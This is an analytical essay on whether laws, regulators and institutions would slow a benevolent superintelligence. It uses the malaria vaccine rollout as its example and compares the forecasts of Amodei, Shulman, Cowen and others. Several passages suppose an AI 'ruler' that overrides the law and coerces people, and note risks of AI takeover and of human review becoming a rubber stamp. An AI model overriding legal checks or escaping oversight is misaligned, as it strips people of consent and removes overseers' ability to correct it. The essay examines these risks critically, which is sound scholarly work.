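# Would politics and institutions limit what a benevolent superintelligence could achieve?

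## What the question asks

Forecasts of very advanced AI often list the good it could do, such as curing diseases, ending famines and lifting countries out of poverty. Most of these goals require other people's cooperation. A cure needs a regulator's approval, a budget and a patient who agrees to take it. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some expect politics and institutions to delay a well-meaning superintelligence by a few years, and others expect them to permanently limit what it achieves. They also disagree about whether anyone should want an AI that could push past such obstacles.

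### From a vaccine design to the last child

Suppose an AI designs a malaria vaccine that is safe and highly effective. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, about 438,000 of them African children, according to WHO's *Malaria vaccines (RTS,S and R21)* (2026). The design step is not very far from present practice. In *Deep learning–enabled scaffolding of spatial arrays of PfCSP epitopes*, Wu, Castro and colleagues (2026) used generative models to design proteins that display fragments of the malaria parasite's surface in the shape a protective antibody recognises, and tested them in mice, with mixed results. An AI-designed component of a coronavirus vaccine has passed a small first safety trial in humans, according to eWeek's *AI-Designed Vaccine Antigen Clears First Human Safety Trial* (2026).

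After a vaccine is designed, it still has to go through trials and approvals. RTS,S, the first real malaria vaccine, spent 23 years in 25 trials and pilot studies, according to Works in Progress' *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023). European regulators cleared it in July 2015. The World Health Organization (WHO), whose recommendation many poorer countries and donors wait for, asked for further pilots and endorsed broad use only in October 2021.

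Someone then has to pay for the vaccines. Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, was short of money, so it cut its planned malaria support through 2030 and aimed to cover 70% of eligible children in areas with moderate or high transmission. A grant of up to $214 million would raise that to 85% if Gavi's board approves it in December 2026, according to *Gavi Seeks Sh28bn Grant to Expand Malaria Vaccination in Africa* (allAfrica, 2026). The receiving countries must also contribute their own money.

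Doses also have to cross borders. Winters and Schilling (2025), in *Approval delays in multi-country COVID-19 trials*, followed the COPCOV trial, which tested old malaria drugs as protection against COVID-19. Even after national authorities had approved the trial, import permits and expiring stock delayed the first recruitment. Inside a country, local health officials take over the work. Nigeria received its first malaria vaccines in late 2024, and two years later they had reached four of its 36 states, as eNCA reported in *Jab by jab, house by house, Nigeria slowly rolls out malaria vaccine* (2026). Health workers can reach some villages in the Niger Delta only by boat.

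Finally, a vaccine depends on parents bringing their children in for every dose. In pilot districts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, about 80% of eligible children got a first dose and 46% got the fourth, according to ABC News' *The new malaria vaccine helps in Africa but faces dosing test* (2026). In Cameroon, the fourth-dose figure was 25%. Parents missed doses because they lacked bus fare or a reminder, or could not leave work. Very few objected to the vaccine. Even a flawless four-dose vaccine would leave more than half of eligible children without the full course if uptake matched the pilot's.

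A *veto point* is a person or body whose agreement a project needs before it can go ahead. In this sequence, the regulator, Gavi's board, a health ministry and each parent are all veto points. A *bottleneck* is the slowest necessary step in a process, which limits the overall speed however fast the other steps become. An AI that cut the design work from years to an afternoon would not have shortened the six years between European clearance of RTS,S and the WHO's endorsement.

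### Superintelligence, benevolence and human constraints

*Superintelligence* here means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, including strategy and persuasion. This is a stronger assumption than some well-known forecasts make. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, complained that this amounts to AIs "a bit smarter than the smartest humans", with no argument for why progress would stop there. The difference matters most for persuasion, because a million excellent scientists might still be poor at winning over a hostile parliament. A superintelligence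 would by definition be very good at persuasion, though that does not guarantee it could win the parliament over.

A *benevolent AI* aims at people's good and will not lie, coerce or break the law to achieve it. An AI could have the goal without accepting these limits. For example, one that cared only about children's survival might be willing to forge an import permit to protect them. The limits matter a great deal to the argument because an AI that will not break the law is bound by any legal obstacle until somebody changes the law, however clever the AI is.

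*Human constraints* are limits on action set by laws, officials, organised interests, habits and people's refusal, as distinct from limits set by physics or missing data. A shortage of money can involve both kinds of limit. Vaccine doses use up labour and materials, which no vote can change, but $214 million is a small sum for rich governments, and it was missing from Gavi's budget because of choices people made. The Delta villages without roads are a similar case, because the rivers are natural but the lack of a road is partly due to past budgets.

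### Time that bodies take and time that committees take

Discussions of AI and progress often fail to distinguish human constraints from missing data, unpredictability and the time physical processes take. Amodei lists these limiting factors separately. They are easy to confuse because several of them usually contribute to the same delay.

A vaccine trial that tests whether protection lasts two years has to run for two years, unless an earlier measurement can predict the result. The RTS,S researchers knew of no signal in the immune system that showed who was protected. As Works in Progress explains, they therefore could not safely generalise from one trial, and repeated the work in several regions and at several doses. They also tested one age group at a time, from older children down to infants, in case of side effects. An AI that discovered a reliable signal might shorten this process considerably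 without any change to the rules.

The six years after 2015 look different, because by a rough count biological processes required only a third of that time. Researchers spent about four years raising funds, hiring staff and setting up the pilots, and about two watching vaccinated children. A safety board reviewed the results in April 2021, and the endorsement followed six months later. The split is not clean, though, because the wait for data also depended on human judgement. Some trial data had shown more meningitis among vaccinated children, and although the WHO did not believe the vaccine was the cause, it wanted to rule that out. The data needed to do so were missing, but people decided how much would be enough by judging what risk was acceptable.

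Winters and Schilling measured committee time more directly. The COPCOV investigators submitted their trial protocol to 55 ethics committees and regulators across 21 countries, and the median wait for a country's initial decision was 104 days. Roughly half of the countries ran their ethics and regulatory reviews one after the other. The median wait was 91 days in countries with an expedited procedure and 122 days in the others. The investigators had spread the trial over many countries partly because nobody could predict early on where the virus would strike, and each added country had its own reviewers.

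Review committees can work much faster when people want them to. During the West African Ebola epidemic, reviewers in Sierra Leone completed most Ebola-related reviews within a month of submission, according to *EBOVAC-Salone*, an account of running a vaccine trial there. But some of the delay an AI would face serves a purpose, and exists because of cases like Pfizer's trial of its antibiotic Trovan during a meningitis outbreak in Nigeria. According to *Ethics, emergencies and Ebola clinical trials*, that trial went ahead quickly and without Nigerian ethical clearance, and many of the children in it died or suffered lasting harm.

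### Adviser, agent or ruler

People who disagree about whether institutions would limit a superintelligence are sometimes imagining it in different jobs. At least three are worth keeping apart.

As an *adviser*, the AI gives its analysis to the people who already make the decisions. It could draft the trial protocol, anticipate each ethics committee's objections, and show Gavi's board where the next dollar would save the most lives, but it would then have to wait for them to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and the key meeting on the first vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. An AI adviser could shorten the notice period only if someone with the authority to change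 it took its advice.

An *agent acting within the law* carries out tasks itself. It could file applications in every country at once, negotiate prices, charter the boats and remind each parent of the fourth dose. allAfrica's *Gavi and Unicef Secure Lower Malaria Vaccine Price* (2026) reports that in October 2026 human negotiators at UNICEF and Gavi used an advance payment to cut the price of RTS,S by about 40%, to €5.50 a dose, a saving that could pay for the full course for up to a million more children. The agent might also take its trials to a *regulatory haven*, a jurisdiction that attracts activity by permitting what others forbid or delay. But it cannot sign for the regulator or consent for the parent.

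A *ruler* can override the law, so it could waive the approvals, seize the boats and order families to the clinic. Committee time might then fall close to zero, but watching the children would still take two years, unless the ruler chose to go without the knowledge. A ruler that used these powers would be coercing people, so it would no longer be a benevolent AI as defined above. People who claim that a superintelligence could simply get past politics therefore often drop one of the limits on means without saying so.

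These jobs can overlap. An adviser that is always right, and that no minister dares to contradict, may in effect become the ruler. But each job starts with different limits. The adviser faces nearly every obstacle in the vaccine case. The agent can remove most of the obstacles that come from poor organisation, but still faces those that can't be removed without somebody's agreement. The ruler is limited mainly by physical constraints and by whatever resistance its rule provokes.

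### Slower, or never

"Limit" can also mean two things. A limit on speed means that the same share of children is protected, but later. A lasting limit lowers the share that is ever protected.

It is hard to tell from a single date whether a limit is a ceiling or a delay. Three countries introduced the malaria vaccine in 2019 and no others followed for the next four years, which might have looked like a ceiling. Then 14 countries joined in 2024 and seven more in 2025, according to Gavi's list. In *Malaria vaccines are working*, Gavi calls this the fastest routine vaccine rollout in its history. The 46% figure for fourth doses could be a ceiling for a four-dose vaccine, since families would still have to pay bus fares and remember appointments. As Amodei points out, a vaccine that needed only one dose would remove that problem.

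Delay can do serious harm. An evaluation in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, summarised in EMPHNET's *New evidence confirms malaria vaccine saves child lives*, estimated that the vaccine averted one in eight deaths among eligible children over four years. A child who died while the pilots were held up for lack of funds could not benefit when the vaccine arrived later. Delay can also permanently prevent a study from getting a result. COPCOV planned to enrol 40,000 people but recruited fewer than 5,000, partly because approvals came after the early waves of infection had passed. Its results were published four years after the pandemic began.

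### The positions

Amodei expects human constraints to slow powerful AI heavily at first, but expects it to find lawful ways around most of them over time, for instance by improving the clinical trial system or making trials less necessary. He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He is less confident about economic growth in poor countries, which depends more on governments, and sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace.

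The opposing position holds that institutions would remain the main limit. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agrees with much of Amodei's essay but regards human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints as "more binding", and so expects slower progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress within a decade, but think the speed of human brains and institutional schedules would hold back good decisions even with superintelligent advisers. These writers differ in degree, since they all think human constraints would matter but would not stop everything.

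A third group of concerns is about what happens if the obstacles fail. *Power concentration* means that very few people, or one AI system, can decide for everyone else without effective checks. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the humans who control superintelligence among the dangers of rapid progress, along with takeover by the AI itself. The veto points that slow a benevolent AI would also slow a malevolent one, or a benevolent one that had made a mistake. Some philosophers would object to unchecked rule by an AI even if it made no mistakes. *Legitimacy* is the right to make decisions that bind others, and making good decisions is not enough to confer it. *Domination* means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, even if it never does. People living under a kind ruler they cannot remove would be dominated in this sense.

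### Why the evidence has to be of several kinds

Nobody can observe a superintelligence dealing with a health ministry, so all the evidence is indirect. Historical cases show what obstacles human reformers met, but a superintelligence might be more persuasive than they were, or might frighten people into resisting more. Cross-country statistics on governments with few checks describe rulers who can't be assumed to be benevolent. Experiments can measure how well present-day AI persuades people, though a far more advanced system may not follow the same trend. A formal model or a careful argument can address superintelligence directly, but only by assuming the quantities in dispute, such as how fast a legislature can be brought to act. Because these methods have different weaknesses, agreement between, say, the historical record and the experiments would be stronger evidence than another historical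 case or another experiment.

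## Arguments that the obstacles would give way

The best-known arguments that human constraints would yield to advanced AI come from Amodei and from Carl Shulman, an independent researcher whose forecasts have influenced many in the field. Amodei expects AI to find lawful ways around most obstacles. Shulman expects competition between countries and between companies to be a major reason the constraints yield. Neither supports his argument with measurements, so readers have to judge each step of the reasoning.

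### What extra intelligence is worth

Amodei borrows an idea from economics. The *marginal return* to an input is the extra output that one more unit of it brings while the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains almost nothing from another pilot. He proposes asking the same thing about intelligence: how much would being smarter help with this task, and how soon? That depends on what else the task needs, and he lists five factors that could hold it back:

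- *Speed of the outside world.* Cells divide and people reply to messages at their own pace, and many experiments have to run one after another because each builds on the last.
- *Need for data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Cleverer physicists would have much the same trouble.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* In a chaotic system small errors grow so fast that a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
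- *Constraints from humans.* Examples are legal requirements on clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

He says an AI with good aims would not want to break laws or harm people to get past human constraints, so his argument applies to a benevolent AI.

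He thinks these factors would severely limit intelligence at first, but that over time it would increasingly "route around" them. AI might help to build a bigger particle accelerator to collect missing data, for example, and a new laboratory method might replace slow experiments on live animals. His examples for human constraints are a better clinical trial system, new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, and science that makes human trials cheaper or less necessary. He does not expect the obstacles ever to disappear completely.

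All three examples still need somebody's permission. A regulator has to agree to change its trial rules. A new jurisdiction needs a government willing to set it up, and patients elsewhere would still depend on their own regulators to accept its results. Better science comes closest to avoiding this, because a laboratory can search for an early sign of immunity without a parliament's approval, but the regulator still decides whether that sign counts as evidence. So the claim that intelligence routes around human constraints amounts to saying that it can make agreement easier to get, or reduce the number of people who have to agree. That seems plausible, but it leaves open how long the remaining people would take to agree.

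Amodei argues that better drugs would speed up trials, because much of the slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. The statistics support his argument, since as a rule of thumb a trial needs about four times as many participants to detect an effect half as large. A small trial can therefore show that a drug with a dramatic effect works. But however well a drug works, researchers must watch about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one person in 10,000. For a vaccine given to healthy children, safety may well determine the size of the study.

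As an example of speed, he cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks approval should arguably have taken two. But COVID-19 was an emergency that had every government's attention, and a cure for an ordinary disease might not be approved as quickly.

### Half the benefits in the poorest countries

Amodei guesses that perhaps 50% of AI-driven health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He doesn't derive the number or say how he would measure the benefits. He notes that centrally organised campaigns have eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio and guinea worm, and argues that AI could plan such campaigns and their logistics better than people do. New science could also make delivery simpler. Instead of treating millions of people, health authorities might release mosquitoes carrying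 a bacterium that keeps them from transmitting disease, or use a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. He adds that reaching 50% would take a huge effort in philanthropy and political advocacy, so his guess depends on a good deal of human cooperation.

He is less confident about economic growth. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, and he finds it plausible that AI finance ministers and central bankers could match or beat that. If AI-driven technologies added as much again, poor countries might grow by 20% a year, though he calls this a dream scenario. The obstacles include corruption, weak institutions and the difficulty of getting governments to take the advice while respecting their right to refuse it. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with him, is more cautious about growth in general. In Conversations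 with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, he predicted 3 to 5%, well below the 20 to 30% of some optimists, partly because the physical world is hard to change with digital technology. The two men are forecasting different things, but the gap suggests that views on growth differ widely even inside one company.

Amodei is least confident about peace and democracy. AI can help both sides of a political conflict, and it could give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. His confidence falls as he moves from scientific research to government to political conflict, roughly as other people's choices come to matter more.

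### The opt-out problem

Some people might refuse the benefits, as opponents of vaccines do now. Amodei calls this the *opt-out problem*. He worries that the people least able to make good decisions will reject the tools that would help them decide better, and so fall further behind. He does not think it ethical to coerce them, but suggests trying to improve people's understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help.

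He suspects the problem would fade. Movements against technology, he says, have usually been more vocal than effective, and most people eventually adopt a new technology when the choice is theirs alone. The technologies that stall tend to be ones that need a collective political decision, and his main example is nuclear power.

This distinction is useful, and it fits the malaria vaccine, which few parents refused. But it may help his case less than he suggests, because many of the goods in his essay come only through collective decisions, such as those about trial rules, aid budgets and power stations. The gene drive, which he also cites, would spare health workers from having to reach millions of people, but no villager could opt out of it, so a few authorities would have to decide for everyone. By his own account, such decisions are the ones that block technologies. Even for individual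 choices, "in the end" is vague. A technology that most people accept only after thirty years would miss his ten-year forecast.

### Amodei's view in 2026

He later put more weight on institutions. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would spread through the economy much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer can install it easily, yet large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups do, because lawyers and security staff must clear it and managers must explain the expense to the people below them. If ordinary office procedure takes months when nobody opposes the tool, contested reforms would presumably take longer.

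He also told Patel that drug discovery would speed up so much that the approval process would jam. Amodei explained why in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory system, partly because regulators assume that most candidates fail and many are unsafe. AI would produce far more candidates and, he wrote, "jam or overload this system" unless it is reformed. Some of the new drugs would work well enough to qualify for faster tracks, but he also wants agencies to decide now what it would take for them to accept, say, a computer prediction of toxicity in place of some animal tests, so that companies don't keep running unnecessary tests for years after the prediction works.

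This is a change of emphasis from 2024. In Amodei's earlier essay, AI helps to improve the trial system, whereas in the later one people have to reform it before the new drugs arrive. He also complains in the later essay that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses, though he grants that governments often have good reasons to move slowly. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough to wield AI's power. But by June he saw policymakers as unusually open to action, because the risks and benefits of AI had become visible.

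He also told Patel that regulators in rich countries find it hard to stop something that is clearly the best option and has a lot of money in it, which he saw as a further reason not to worry much. Shulman had already made a much bolder version of this argument.

### One country that says yes

Shulman set out his case in June 2024 in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) He imagines a world in which AI and robots can do nearly every job, so that the number of human workers no longer limits output and machines can build more machines. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

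1. Rich countries restrict building heavily. In New York and San Francisco, legal limits have pushed house prices to several times the cost of construction.
2. Other places build very fast when the reward is large, as Dubai and many Chinese cities have done.
3. Suppose the United States forgoes incomes of a million dollars or more per person because it won't allow the new factories. If the United Arab Emirates could multiply its income a hundredfold by allowing them, it probably would. It would then be a regulatory haven.
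4. People elsewhere would see the results and want the same. Their governments would also fear falling behind militarily.
5. The restrictive countries would loosen their rules, or lose most of their relative wealth and power.

Shulman thinks AI would be harder to hold back than nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which regulation has restrained for decades without permissive countries forcing others to follow. France gets cheap electricity from its reactors, but it could not supply the whole world or sell power at a tenth of the price of fossil fuels, so other countries felt little pressure to copy it. Nor did any country become militarily helpless for lack of civilian reactors. Nuclear weapons did bring a decisive advantage, and every major power either built them or relied on an ally that had them. He expects an automated economy to offer a similar military advantage and far larger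 economic gains.

Wiblin suggested that people who had suddenly become rich might want to slow down and protect what they had. Shulman agreed that governments might choose not to go as fast as possible, but said that a serious slowdown would require the great powers to limit their fear of one another. He was willing to debate whether the chance of such a slowdown was 10% or 90%, but he rejected using local housing rules to predict how states would behave when facing an industrial revolution packed into a few years.

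Shulman is right that this inference looks weak. But step 3 needs more than a willing government. The Emirates have the land and energy a haven needs, but they would have to import advanced chips and the machines that make them. Shulman mentions that the United States and some of its partners already restrict exports of advanced AI chips to a number of countries. A state that wanted to hold the new industry back could refuse to supply a haven as well as refuse to become one.

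If hosting the new economy could also bring military dominance, stronger states would have a reason to stop a small haven early. Wiblin raised a related worry that one bloc might treat another's sudden advance as almost a hostile act. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a podcast recorded in June 2026, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers an AI venture that middle powers might finance with public debt. He says it would be "wide open to US coercion and domestic backlash" and concludes that it probably won't happen. Leicht was discussing a speculative project with no business case, whereas Shulman assumes that the payoff is enormous and visible. But the first country to act would have to do so before the payoff is visible. A haven protected by a great power would have a much better chance, and a great power might become the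 haven itself.

Havens also suit some goods better than others. A country that allows robot factories can export cheap machines regardless of the buyers' building rules. But it can't vaccinate a child in Cameroon without the consent of the Cameroonian government and the child's parents. It may not even be able to test a malaria vaccine at home, since the trial has to take place where people catch malaria. Shulman's argument is strong for industrial output, given his assumptions about technology, but it applies much less to benefits that people must accept where they live.

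### Cheap lawyers and good advisers

Shulman's other arguments concern procedure in countries that keep their existing rules. He told 80,000 Hours that unlimited cheap AI lawyers would help people get through terrible paperwork, and that AI could also work as bureaucrats and advise politicians and voters. This would help most where an applicant is entitled to a permit but can't manage the work of getting one. A small charity trying to run a trial in 21 countries, for example, might benefit a lot.

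In the second part of the interview, Shulman illustrated the advisers' role with COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped others from testing for the virus while it developed its own test, which then failed. Shulman argued that a trusted AI could have told the president how many lives and votes this delay would lose, and which decision would end it. It could also have protected officials who acted, since they could have cited its publicly known, reliable advice if things went wrong. This matters because officials often delay when they fear blame for a mistake more than they value a success. Better information could therefore speed up an institution without overriding anybody, provided people can check that the AI is honest, which he regards as a critical condition.

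Opponents can use AI lawyers too. A developer usually needs every approval, while an objector may need only one successful challenge, so making legal work cheap for both could easily increase delay. Courts and agencies would receive more and better filings. Using AI to read them might shrink the queues again, but it wouldn't shorten a 15-day notice period. Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. This would protect people against an overbearing state, but it would also make it harder for a well-meaning state to act quickly.

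Wiblin put a version of this objection to Shulman, saying that because politics is partly a contest for power, an opposition party might ask its AI how to make the government fail. Shulman answered that such sabotage works mainly because voters blame the wrong people. He argued that if even 5% of voters switched sides because of honest AI assessments, parties would have a strong reason to produce good results. This is a fair answer to sabotage, but it doesn't deal with sincere conflicts of interest, since a homeowner who fights a power line past her garden may already understand that the region needs it.

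### Signing what the AI wrote

Shulman expects any legal requirement that a human make the decision to weaken over time. Chief executives and politicians already sign documents that their subordinates wrote, and a person could likewise approve whatever an AI recommended. Where the rule cost a lot of money, there would also be pressure to repeal it. Wiblin added that once bolder companies had handed decisions to AI and earned more, the cautious ones would follow.

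For companies this seems quite likely. Christian Catalini, a researcher at MIT's Sloan School of Management, describes a related problem in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* (2026): AI can take on ever more work, while the human capacity to verify it stays biologically limited. A manager who gets a thousand good recommendations a day can't examine each one, and a rival who doesn't try to will move faster. A medicines regulator is under less pressure, because no competitor can put it out of business.

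Where rubber-stamping does spread, it removes the delay because reviewers no longer check what they approve. That may be harmless if the signature was always a formality. But an ethics committee that approved every protocol unread would also approve another trial like Pfizer's Trovan study, and would no longer stop a mistaken or malicious AI. A benevolent AI might therefore want to keep human review working, for instance by sending reviewers fewer and clearer decisions, even if that meant some delay. Rubber-stamping also can't replace a patient's consent, which is valid only if the patient understands what she is agreeing to.

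### What competition pays for

Even if competition does remove the obstacles, it may not remove them for the most valuable things. In Shulman's own nuclear examples, rivalry between states favoured the technology that gave them power over each other. The great powers overcame every difficulty to get the bomb, while many countries did not build reactors that could have reduced deaths from air pollution.

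Amodei gave Patel the example of chip sales to China, from his own industry. He believes that restricting them is plainly in America's security interest and that almost everyone in Congress shares the underlying aim. He says the sales went ahead anyway because they were worth so much money. Others dispute his view of chip exports, but if he is right about why the restrictions failed, the financial pressure that would help get a good drug past a slow regulator also helps companies get past rules that protect people.

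AI development may be another case. In December 2026 Amodei again called for it to slow down (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*). A month earlier, ABC News had reported a group's finding that his company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). A company can consistently want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone, but this suggests how hard it is for one company to act on a preference that its rivals don't share.

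The malaria vaccine is at the other extreme. Neither profit nor fear would push governments to clear its path, because the children who need it have little money and protecting them gives no country a military advantage. Amodei told Patel that he worries less about benefits stalling in rich countries than about the developing world, where markets often don't function. Anthropic works with philanthropists and with organisations that deliver medicine there because, he said, he does not think the benefits will reach those countries on their own.

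## Arguments that institutions would remain the main limit

Rich countries have the money and the rivalries that the malaria vaccine lacks, but several economists expect institutions to hold AI back there too. Cowen called such obstacles "more binding" than Amodei allows and gave his reasons in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). He is optimistic about the technology but has doubts about the people and organisations that have to work with it, and he has kept those doubts as the models have improved.

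### Cost disease and the weakest input

Cowen begins with *cost disease*, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Mozart's day, but a factory worker now produces far more. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, as do other services that depend on people's time. If people keep buying these services, the sectors that improve slowest take up a growing share of the economy.

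In a hypothetical country, 100 workers earn equal pay. Half make goods and half care for the sick, and people always want goods and care in the same proportion. AI then makes the goods workers ten times as productive. About nine people can now supply the goods, and the other 91 work in care. Care rises from 50% to 91% of spending, but total output rises by only 82%, because each patient needs as much of a nurse's time as before. The example exaggerates the effect, since people usually buy more of whatever becomes cheap, but it shows how progress in one sector can make total output depend more on the other.

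Cowen argues that a large part of the American economy already consists of government and subsidised sectors that will adopt AI slowly or use it badly. He once told an AI enthusiast that the way to convince him of this would be to have him sit in on a university's faculty senate. In May 2026 he estimated that the slow sectors, including government, higher education, health care and nonprofits, make up 40 to 50% of US GDP, according to Lichtenberg's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026).

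His second argument is about bottlenecks. Like Amodei, he expects approvals at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to limit the pace of progress once AI produces many more good drug ideas. In a remark he reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, he said that the stronger the AI, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you", and listed those factors as energy, human stupidity, regulation, data and institutional sluggishness. He also uses the *O-ring model*, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It holds that the worst performer determines the result in some kinds of work, and he argues that humans will be the worst performers once AI joins the team.

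Cowen adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more than others, which suggests to him that extra intelligence does not raise output dramatically. This evidence seems weaker because it comes from differences among humans, who cannot be copied a million times or replace the rest of their team.

### Half a percentage point

Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, taking the United States from about 2% to 2.5%. After 30 years, incomes would be about 16% higher than without AI. This is a small gain from a technology that he also expects to make the world very different, and he explains part of the gap by saying that growth statistics measure new things badly. In Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, a 2026 podcast interview, he gives the example of a cure for pancreatic cancer, whose price would fall from infinity to some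 finite sum.

In the same interview, Cowen predicts that over about 40 years we will "basically cure everything that kills people". So he expects institutions to delay medical progress for a long time, but doesn't claim that they will limit it permanently. The difference between 40 years and the decade in Amodei's forecast still matters greatly to anyone who falls ill in the meantime.

Cowen's half-point forecast requires bottlenecks to hold back most of the faster sectors as well as the slow ones. If 45% of the economy gained nothing from AI and total growth still rose by half a point, the other 55% would be growing only about 0.9 points faster. When the interviewer, Joel Hellermark, asked about this, Cowen said that few important fields were free of bottlenecks, with coding the obvious exception. He also pointed to the late 1990s, when software and better inventory management raised US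 productivity growth by about half a point. He accepts that AI is much better than that software, but says the pace depends on people's adoption of it. One boom is weak evidence for a forecast, and its size depends on what one counts. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy, puts the boost from broadband in the same period at about one point.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas start from a similar point but are less pessimistic. They believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call growth above 10% within 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They suggest a baseline of 4 to 5%, which would roughly double incomes in 15 years. Double-digit growth would require several conditions to hold at once, such as automation spreading quickly through the whole economy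 and people continuing to spend heavily on whatever machines produce. Standard growth theory doesn't rule this out, they say, but they have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Other forecasts range from Amodei's 10 to 20% a year to the economist Daron Acemoglu's 0.5% in total over a decade, according to Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026).

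Cowen told Hellermark that he would raise his estimate immediately if he saw inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to adopt AI. He sees no logical barrier to this but thinks it is highly unlikely. He expects that start-ups will often have to displace the old institutions, which can take a generation. Better models alone would not change his mind, and he thinks they could even make matters worse, because people will resent AIs more and feel more threatened as AIs become smarter.

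### Housing, energy, transport and health

Eli Dourado, an economist then at Utah State University, made a similar case in early 2023 in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, where he considered what AI could do for each of four large American industries.

In housing he blamed land-use rules, as Shulman later did, and saw no clear way for AI to change them, because local politics runs on personal trust and beating the other side. He had once expected the internet to break the estate agents' cartel, yet agents still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes. In energy, anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a pipeline or a transmission line faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. He knew of no reason to think AI would shorten these delays, though it might help design better turbines and batteries.

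His examples from transport included a ban on supersonic flight over the United States, then 50 years old, and the Biden administration's opposition to cutting freight train crews by even one person. In health, the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of what he called industry dysfunction. He expected AI to transform media, where nobody needs a permit, but media make up perhaps 2% of the world economy. Computers and smartphones had already changed daily life without much lasting effect on productivity, and he thought AI might do the same unless people did the hard political work in the bigger industries.

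Marginal Revolution's *You Can See the End of the Great Stagnation Everywhere* (2025) reported Dourado's latest figure for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Productivity had fallen at an annual rate of 3.88% in the first quarter. This is weak support for his view, because quarterly figures are volatile and, as the same post noted, it was too early for AI to have had an effect.

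Even Dourado expected bad institutions to delay cures for cancer and ageing by years rather than block them. In *Eli Dourado AMA* (2023), an online question session, a reader offered him a choice of two magic buttons. One would create ideal laws and regulations for progress. The other would bring huge scientific breakthroughs, including those cures and a benevolent AI, but leave the existing rules in place. Dourado chose the breakthroughs, reasoning that the cures would get through the FDA in several years and that benevolent AI, like nanotechnology, would start out without a regulator to slow it down. However, he valued the ideal rules at perhaps ten or more years of research and said it wouldn't take much to change his answer.

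### Speed limits on diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. They argue that AI methods must be invented, turned into products and adopted, and that organisations must also change how they work for the technology to spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a better model doesn't immediately bring greater benefits.

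*AI as Normal Technology* uses electricity as its main analogy. According to a summary of the paper, electric motors existed by the 1880s, but factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s because owners had to physically redesign them. Cowen uses the same history, though he expects AI to spread faster than electricity did.

It is unclear how far the analogy applies to a superintelligence. Factory owners had to discover the right layout by trial and error, but a superintelligence might work it out on the first day, leaving only the time needed to raise money, rebuild and retrain. Narayanan and Kapoor don't address this case because they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. They also say they don't know what would come after the advanced AI they describe.

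They have not changed their position since. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they found it strange that interest in their essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, since one product release is poor evidence about the long run. By the same reasoning, one impressive release would be poor evidence against their view. But according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has also described a foreseeable future in which human chief executives hand most or all big decisions to AI. If that happened, the AI could reorganise the company as well as supply the product, and some of the speed limits would presumably loosen.

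### If AI ran the companies and the agencies

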